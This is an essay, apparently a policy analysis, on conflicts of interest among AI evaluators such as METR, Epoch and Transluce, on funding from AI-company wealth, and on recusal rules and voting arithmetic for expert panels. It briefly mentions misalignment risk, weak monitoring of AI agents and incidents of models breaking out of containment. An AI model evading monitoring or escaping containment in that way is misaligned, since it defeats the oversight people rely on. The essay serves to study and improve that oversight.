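Transluce accepts donations from AI company employees. In 2025, 32 per cent of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from that of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy in November 2026. But Transluce would probably have to lay off staff if it lost the Anthropic employees' donations, and its staff know this when they test Claude.

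Transluce's policy has a gap that could soon matter. It counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they gave the money. If an Anthropic engineer resigns in March and donates $5 million of her shares in April, the gift will not count toward the percentage, even if most of her remaining wealth is in Anthropic. Transluce could close the gap by counting gifts from anyone who holds a large stake in a developer.

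Both organisations could also publish how often they recuse people. Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. If the standard also required a yearly count of recusals, outsiders would have a rough idea of whether anyone uses these rules.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. On the same day Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the work.

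OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and a public dispute began in January 2025 after a contractor complained online. Epoch's leaders said their contract had prevented them from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

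OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke this promise, but a developer can benefit from having the answers without training on them. For example, it could try several versions of a model on the problems and announce the one that did best. Epoch later tested the public release of o3, and it scored about 10 per cent. That does not prove that OpenAI misused the data, since the released model was different and OpenAI's own test had used more computing power.

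After the dispute, Epoch published who owned the problems and who could see them. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would be reason to suspect it had benefited from the solutions. But with just 50 problems, only a large gap would be informative, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could score anywhere between 13 and 37 per cent by chance.

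In March 2025 Coefficient Giving, which does not sell AI models, gave Epoch $70,000 for FrontierMath. The disclosure of OpenAI's funding in December 2024 helped readers interpret scores, but it came too late for any mathematician who would not have wanted to write test questions for OpenAI. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing any contract that keeps the funder secret.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

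Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models on 14 August 2026. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR then reviewed the sections on misalignment and on models that automate AI research.

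Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer after working with it on several earlier reviews. The first, in 2025, covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky had helped to write. For the company's February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. This is a good habit because readers can see what changed after METR talked to the company.

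METR's misalignment review came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

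The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

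On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

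METR published two more pieces of work on 5 November, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a broader study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares the terms.

| | Misalignment review, October | Automated research review, November | Study of research acceleration, November |
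|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Extensive private data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact anything | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

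METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic said the redactions in the broader study were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a plausible reason, and METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation where another expert might have reached a different one. A second evaluator that doesn't share donors or an office with METR could address this by reading the same evidence and publishing whether it agrees.

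The old veto caused a different problem, because a company that can block reviews may let the public see only the ones it finds tolerable, and an evaluator may soften its wording to avoid a veto. There is no sign that this happened in October, but Anthropic could have blocked the next review. Removing the veto was therefore an improvement, even though the public saw less of the evidence in November.

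Anthropic's announcement also gives a standard for independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but the operational part is less clear because its team works at Anthropic's desks and on Anthropic's computers for as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges emphasizes this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisor leave.

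METR has criticized other companies too. In October it reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. Earlier in the year it had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Joint assessments like this may protect an evaluator, because a company that withdraws will stand out if its competitors stay.

METR's record suggests that its social ties have not made it timid, but it is weaker evidence of how METR would act if the stakes were higher. In each of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and such a review does not stop a release or alarm investors. METR will face a harder test when it thinks the risk is high and the company disagrees.

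Ajeya Cotra, who once led AI grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, doubts that audits can do much yet. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. If she is right, even a fully independent evaluator would mostly be giving an opinion. Readers would need the underlying evidence to judge it, so large redactions would do more harm.

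### OpenAI's dismissals

Evaluators learn a lot from talking with company staff, who can tell them which files to ask for and which results looked odd. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which may have made such conversations riskier.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

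Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

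The two accounts may be more compatible than they sound. A researcher can reveal something confidential in a conversation that is part of his job, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the three shared.

The effect on their former colleagues is easier to predict. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know which remarks to METR might get her fired will probably say less, and METR will then depend more on what managers choose to provide. Friendships between evaluators and staff might partly make up for this, since people confide in friends. But oversight would then depend on the ties that worry critics, and METR could not easily cite what it learned.

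A written agreement would be better. In it, a company could name the staff who may speak freely to an evaluator, list the few subjects they must avoid, such as trade secrets about training, and promise not to punish them for anything else they say. The evaluator could keep a record of these conversations and publish how many took place. Some employees would still be cautious, because a manager can hold back a promotion without giving a reason.

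### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, a power that no evaluator has. Anthropic described the arrangement in its October 2026 filing to go public, which Fortune summarized. Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they don't become richer when its share price rises. The Trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend the rules. The seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of the Trust's directors.

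The stock rule covers the most obvious conflict but not personal and professional ties. When Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023, a critic pointed out that all of them had links to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, was then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy.

| First trustees | Link to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founded a research centre that received more than $40 million from it |
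| Kanika Bahl | Runs Evidence Action, a health charity that received more than $100 million from it over seven years |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Was managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew |
| Paul Christiano | Had been a technical adviser to it since 2012 |
| Zach Robinson | Worked there for three years, partly as chief of staff |

None of these links gave a trustee a financial interest in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had good reasons to fund some of the work, and people who want a company to put safety first might look for trustees among people they know. But the trustees' main job is to replace directors who fail in their duty, possibly against the founders' wishes. That is harder for someone in the founders' circle, and five such people may share blind spots.

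Two of the five soon left because of their other work. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with policy work at RAND, which he led, and Christiano left when he joined the US AI Safety Institute. Later trustees have included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky was a visiting scholar there. They widened the group's experience, but existing trustees elect new ones and can still choose people from their own circle.

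Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the word "directly" matters more. A trustee with an ordinary pension fund may soon own a little Anthropic stock through it, which is harmless. A trustee would have a more serious indirect interest if she ran a charity and Anthropic's founders or employees gave it a large part of their fortunes. Her charity's budget would rise and fall with the company's value, even if she owned no shares. Anthropic could require trustees to declare such donations and could publish them.

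### When AI companies' shareholders fund AI safety

In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's founders said they would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledges are not legally binding and name no recipients. Months before the company's shares began trading on 19 November, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated that the pledges could come to $37.8 billion. The closing price on the first day of trading valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

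Even a small part of this money would be a large sum for AI safety. If the founders gave away a tenth of $37.8 billion each year and 15 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $570 million a year, roughly what the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025. Employees have shares too. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic has also contributed 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei cited in a reply to critics as one of the company's costly choices.

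Critics expect the donors' preferences to shape the field more than any direct pressure would. Many Anthropic shareholders think the company should stay at the frontier and make its models safer, so they will give to groups that help with this, such as those that test models or improve training. A group that wants to halt frontier development will find fewer donors among them. After ten years, most of the surviving organisations might share the company's assumptions even though nobody asked them to.

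This prediction depends on the donors broadly agreeing. Anthropic has thousands of employees, some of whom may fund its opponents. Governments and older foundations are also funding the field. Coefficient Giving expects to work with new donors, but Alexander Berger told Semafor that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

One commentator predicts that, if the worry is justified, more than 40 per cent of AI safety non-profits' money will come from Anthropic shares within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The first prediction is a fair measure of dependence. The second is a weaker test, because those groups might grow slowly for other reasons, such as a lack of strong applicants. It would help to know how donors rated proposals from both kinds of group before deciding which to fund.

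### Possible remedies

Companies could pay into a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on the company it tests. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropists in 2023, is a small example. It had a little over $10 million, less than a third of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Redwood. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, but the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, published the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

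A pool protects an evaluator from one angry company but not from several. If all four companies dislike research that supports stricter laws, they can let the pool shrink. A compulsory fee, set by law and based on each company's revenue, would solve this, though the government could pressure evaluators by changing the fee. A pool of donations from employees would still rise and fall with AI share prices.

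A regulator or other third party, rather than the company, could choose the evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

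The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk of misalignment. An AI regulator would have only a few qualified evaluators to choose from, and if most of them had the same main donor and many of the same friends, assigning them at random would change little. Companies would also worry about giving their secrets to an evaluator they had not picked. But a regulator could begin by letting each company reject one candidate without giving a reason, which would still be much better than letting the company choose its own evaluator.

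The third proposal is a cooling-off period, in which evaluators would wait, perhaps for a year, before joining a company they had tested. Without one, a METR researcher could criticize Anthropic's monitoring and apply for a job there the next day, and the hope of that job might affect what she writes. A similar wait could apply to people moving from a company to an evaluation organization, or the organization could keep new staff off work on their former employer.

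Cooling-off periods would make it harder for evaluators to hire. Barnes has said that METR already struggles to compete with what AI companies pay, and a researcher who would have to give up a year of such offers might never join. METR could pay researchers during the wait, but that would be expensive for a non-profit. California also generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to impose the rule. A shorter wait that covered only a review's lead authors would deter fewer recruits.

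## The same ties under each set of rules

Suppose a panel has to judge whether an AI company's new model is safe to release, and one candidate for the panel is Nora, a specialist in testing models. She shares a house with a researcher at the company who owns some of its stock. Her fiancé lives elsewhere, and his sister is an executive at the company. Nora works at a non-profit whose main donor, a private foundation, owns stock in the company. She worked for the company until 14 months ago and kept none of its stock.

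The shared house and the engagement resemble ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017, so the case is plausible. The FDA, the IPCC, the NIH, the EU's AI panel and Coefficient Giving would handle it quite differently. This comparison treats the model as the drug, report or application under review. For Coefficient Giving, it assumes that Nora also investigates grants part-time and that the company has applied for a grant.

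| Rules | Who receives her answers | Can the public see them? | What can exclude her |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Ethics staff | No, unless she needs a waiver for a financial conflict | A finding that a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless the agency authorizes her to take part |
| IPCC | The leaders of her working group | Only if she stays despite an unresolved conflict | A conflict that she and the leaders can't resolve |
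| NIH | The official who runs the review | No | A listed tie, or the official's judgement about any other |
| EU panel | Commission officials | Yes, the whole declaration | The officials' judgement; they can reject her or keep her out of certain tasks and votes |
| Coefficient Giving | The legal team, then her manager and the grant's other approvers | No | The legal team's recommendation |

The FDA would publish nothing about Nora, because none of her ties needs a waiver. The criminal law on financial conflicts, which NIH reproduces on its ethics site, does not cover the interests of a fiancé, a housemate or an employer's donor. But it covers her employer's own interests, so if the foundation gave some of its shares to her employer, the law would apply to Nora until her employer sold them.

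The next table gives the wording that determines whether she has to report each tie. An asterisk means the answer depends on someone's judgement, usually her own.

| Rules | Housemate at the company | Fiancé's sister, an executive | Employer's main donor, a shareholder | Job that ended 14 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | "member of the employee's household" | "circumstances other than those specifically described"* | The same catch-all* | Too old for "within the last year", so the same catch-all* |
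| IPCC | Someone with "substantial common personal" interests* | "any other aspect of your background or present circumstances"* | "sponsoring or funding entities"* | Normally outside a policy that applies "only to current conflicts of interest"* |
| NIH | Not on the list* | Not on the list, which includes only her own siblings* | Not on the list* | Employer not on the list, but collaborators count for three years |
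| EU panel | "any other elements"* | "any other elements", because family means "spouse, children and parents"* | Support from "a legal entity or other body" | Jobs "within the past 5 years" |
| Coefficient Giving | "close friends", if he is one* | "romantic partners" | "any other interests"* | "prior employers" |

In 14 of the 20 cells, the outcome depends on someone's judgement. Even where Nora clearly has to report a tie, officials usually have to decide whether it excludes her. The exception is the NIH's rule on collaborators, which would normally exclude her if people she had worked with in the past three years built the model.

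### Housemates, partners, siblings and donors

Only the US appearance rule specifically covers housemates, and it applies here partly because the researcher owns shares. Under the Office of Government Ethics regulation, the employer of a spouse, parent or child can count, but a housemate's employer does not. If he sold his shares and had no part in presenting the model, Nora might have to report him only under the catch-all. If he moved out, he would no longer belong to her household, though they might be just as close.

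The housemate's job matters too. In one of the regulation's examples, a defence official tests a contractor's aircraft electronics, and the official's adult child joins the contractor's human resources division. The official could reasonably keep testing them, because the child's work has nothing to do with the electronics. An ethics officer might similarly worry less about a housemate who recruits staff than about one who trained the model.

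Coefficient Giving has the broadest rule for unmarried partners, listing them without any condition. The NIH includes domestic partners, the US appearance rule covers a partner who lives with the official, and the EU form covers only registered partners. In Nora's case, the difficulty is her fiancé's sister, since he has no stake in the company himself, and no list clearly covers a partner's sibling.

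Marriage might change this under the US rule, even though it presumably won't change Nora's feelings about the sister much. The rule covers "a relative with whom the employee has a close personal relationship". A sister-in-law could qualify, and as an executive she might represent the company in the review. Marriage would make less difference on the EU form, since its definition of close family leaves out siblings and in-laws.

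No set of rules specifically covers shares in the company held by her employer's donor. The IPCC comes closest, because under the guidance attached to its form, authors should declare relevant interests of their employers and of organisations that fund them. The EU form covers support for an applicant's research organisation, but only from businesses, non-profits, governments and similar bodies. Read literally, it covers a grant from a billionaire's foundation but not a personal donation from the billionaire. A reader of the form would also have to find out separately what the foundation owns.

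Coefficient Giving's staff always need approval before they take wages from anyone else, so the lawyers would know about Nora's job at the non-profit, but they might not know who pays for the job.

The rules differ most in their look-back periods. The FDA has some flexibility in applying its own, and according to GAO, the FDA's draft guidance describes situations in which a relationship more than a year old could still raise doubts. The NIH's approach seems sensible for a field where people change jobs often, because it covers the people Nora worked with as well as her employer.

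### Why catch-all questions are unreliable

A catch-all question is useful because nobody can list every relationship that might matter. But Nora might mention her fiancé's sister, while another expert with the same ties might leave the box blank in good faith.

The five bodies give Nora different incentives when deciding how much to disclose. Coefficient Giving never penalizes staff for reporting too much, and can treat failure to report a conflict as poor performance. The IPCC also encourages people to report a tie if in doubt, and promises confidentiality. The EU publishes the answers, which helps outsiders but gives her a reason to be brief about other people's private lives.

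The European Commission's form requires applicants to warn close family about publication, but not people named under the catch-all question, so a housemate's name could appear on a government website without warning. A panel could avoid this by publishing "shares a home with an employee of the company" and keeping the name confidential.

Discretionary decisions may also go unrecorded. Under the US rules, an official who authorizes someone to take part despite an appearance issue has to write the decision down only if that person asks. Once authorized, Nora could not later recuse herself over the same circumstances. Such authorizations are fairly common at the FDA, which granted 201 of them for 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014, according to research that GAO cites.

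An official who considered Nora's ties one at a time might clear her on each one, because the donor's stake is remote, her old job is over, plenty of people share houses, and she may hardly know her future sister-in-law. Together, though, the ties mean that a harsh verdict could hurt someone she lives with, her fiancé's family, her employer's funding and her former colleagues. An ethics officer who considered all four should probably not let Nora vote on this model, though Nora might be a good judge of another company's.

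### What recusal costs

If Nora joined the EU's AI panel, recusing herself could make it harder for the panel to warn about the company. A formal alert needs the support of 31 of the 60 members, and a request for a provider's documents needs 20. The European Commission's regulation requires a majority "of the members". If this includes recused members, as a literal reading suggests, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against.

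| Members recused | Members left | Support needed for an alert | Support needed to request documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 62% | 40% |
| 20 | 40 | 77.5% | 50% |
| 29 | 31 | 100% | 65% |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 67% |

Suppose 60 per cent of the members think a model is dangerous, and those with ties to the company are as likely to think so as the rest. The alert gets 36 votes and passes if nobody is recused, but it gets 24 and fails if 20 members are recused, although opinion on the panel is the same.

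This could reward a company for having many weak ties to the panel. If it funded the laboratories of 30 members and those members had to stay out, the others could not issue an alert about its models, even if they all agreed. There is no sign that any company has tried this, but a voting rule should not make it possible.

The simplest fix would be to leave recused members out of the total, so that 21 votes out of 40 would be enough. But if nearly everyone had a tie and only ten members were eligible, six people could issue an alert. A minimum of perhaps 15 votes would prevent that. The panel can add details to the voting procedure in its own rules, but it presumably can't go below the majority that the regulation requires, so the Commission might have to amend the regulation or explain officially which members count toward the total.

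Substitutes would also help. The FDA can appoint a temporary member for a single meeting, but the EU uses its reserve list to replace members who have left, not those who must miss one vote.

The panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which people lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and what the companies had changed since. At least two panel members used to work for OpenAI, so the secretariat can't wait until the first alert to decide on recusals.

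### When members share a donor

A small panel can run out of eligible members even sooner. A panel of 12 might need at least seven members with no tie to the company. If each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of having a tie, the panel has about an 88 per cent chance of meeting that requirement. If each member has a 50 per cent chance of having a tie, the panel's chance falls to about 39 per cent.

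These figures are unreliable for AI safety, because the ties are often not independent. Suppose six of the 12 members work for organisations with the same main donor, and there is a 30 per cent chance that this donor owns shares in the company. If it does, all six have a tie, and at most six members can be free. The other six each have a separate 30 per cent risk, as before. Each member is still as likely to have a tie, but the chance of having at least seven free members falls from 88 per cent to about 70 per cent.

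Clustering can also make a shortage less likely. With a 50 per cent risk, the chance of having enough people rises from 39 to about 49 per cent under the same arrangement, because there is a good chance that the donor owns no shares, which leaves all six free. The average number of ties is therefore a poor guide to how often a panel will fail. A secretariat would learn more by listing its members' main donors and checking what those donors own.

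A panel chosen purely for expertise is likely to include members who share a donor. If half of the qualified candidates depend on one donor, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has about a 61 per cent chance of including at least six of them. The donor may also own shares in several companies, and those members would then have to miss several reviews. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

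### Experts from nearby fields

A panel can appoint people whose careers have not depended on AI companies or on the main AI safety donors, such as statisticians, security engineers and virologists. In the earlier example, each member of a panel of 12 has a 50 per cent chance of a tie. Replacing four of them with people who have no ties raises the chance of having at least seven members without ties from 39 to about 86 per cent.

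The EU panel already allows for this, since its call for applicants required expertise in only one of eight areas, including cybersecurity, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power. A virologist doesn't need to know how a company trained its model to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

She would be less useful if the question were whether the company had tested the model under favourable conditions. Like the unconnected reviewer in the earlier grant example, she would also make more random errors. Outsiders need time to learn the subject, so they suit a standing panel better than one that has two weeks to review a model.

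### Testimony without a vote

Nora may know which of the company's tests tend to miss problems, and the panel would lose that information if it excluded her completely. It could instead question her as a witness and then vote without her.

The FDA can similarly let a guest speaker with a conflict take part without a formal waiver, as long as the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting and the transcript records it. Of the 22 guest speakers at the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, 15 made a statement about their financial interests. But the FDA does not publish how it decides which conflicts are acceptable in a speaker.

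In the EU, the panel's chair can ask for a hearing with outside experts if at least three members want one. The Commission then publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded. Such hearings suit general questions about testing better than questions about one company's secrets, because most panel members can't read a provider's confidential documents.

A witness can still influence the result, especially if she knows more than anyone who votes. Members could write down their own assessments before hearing Nora, and she could leave before the discussion. She would still have some influence, but the others would have her claims on record and could check them.

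Her role as an outside witness matters under the EU's voting rule, because if the Commission made her a member and then recused her, she would probably still count towards the 60. People who expect to be recused from most of the important cases are therefore more useful as witnesses than as members.

### Limits on shared ties

A limit would apply when the panel chooses its members, before anyone knows which company it will review. For example, a panel of 12 could allow no more than three members whose employers have the same main donor. If that donor turned out to own shares in a company under review, the panel would lose at most three members, leaving at least nine.

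The EU panel's arithmetic suggests a similar limit for ties to a single company. If an alert should never need more than two-thirds of the members who can vote, no more than 13 of the 60 can have ties that would lead to recusal. With 13 recused, 31 of the other 47 (66 per cent) have to agree. With 14 recused, 31 of 46 (just over 67 per cent) have to agree.

Governments already accept limits of this kind for nationality on the EU and UN panels, but donors are harder to count. A rule would need to define a main donor, perhaps as one that supplies more than half of an organisation's income over three years. It would also need to count separate foundations that spend the same person's money as one donor.

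A strict limit could also exclude some of the best candidates when one funder supplies most of the money in a field. The regulation allows for this problem with nationality by making its requirements depend partly on whether the panel can still cover the relevant expertise. It also requires the Commission to prefer the candidate from the underrepresented gender when two are equally qualified. A similar, gentler rule for donors could favor the candidate who doesn't share the panel's most common donor.
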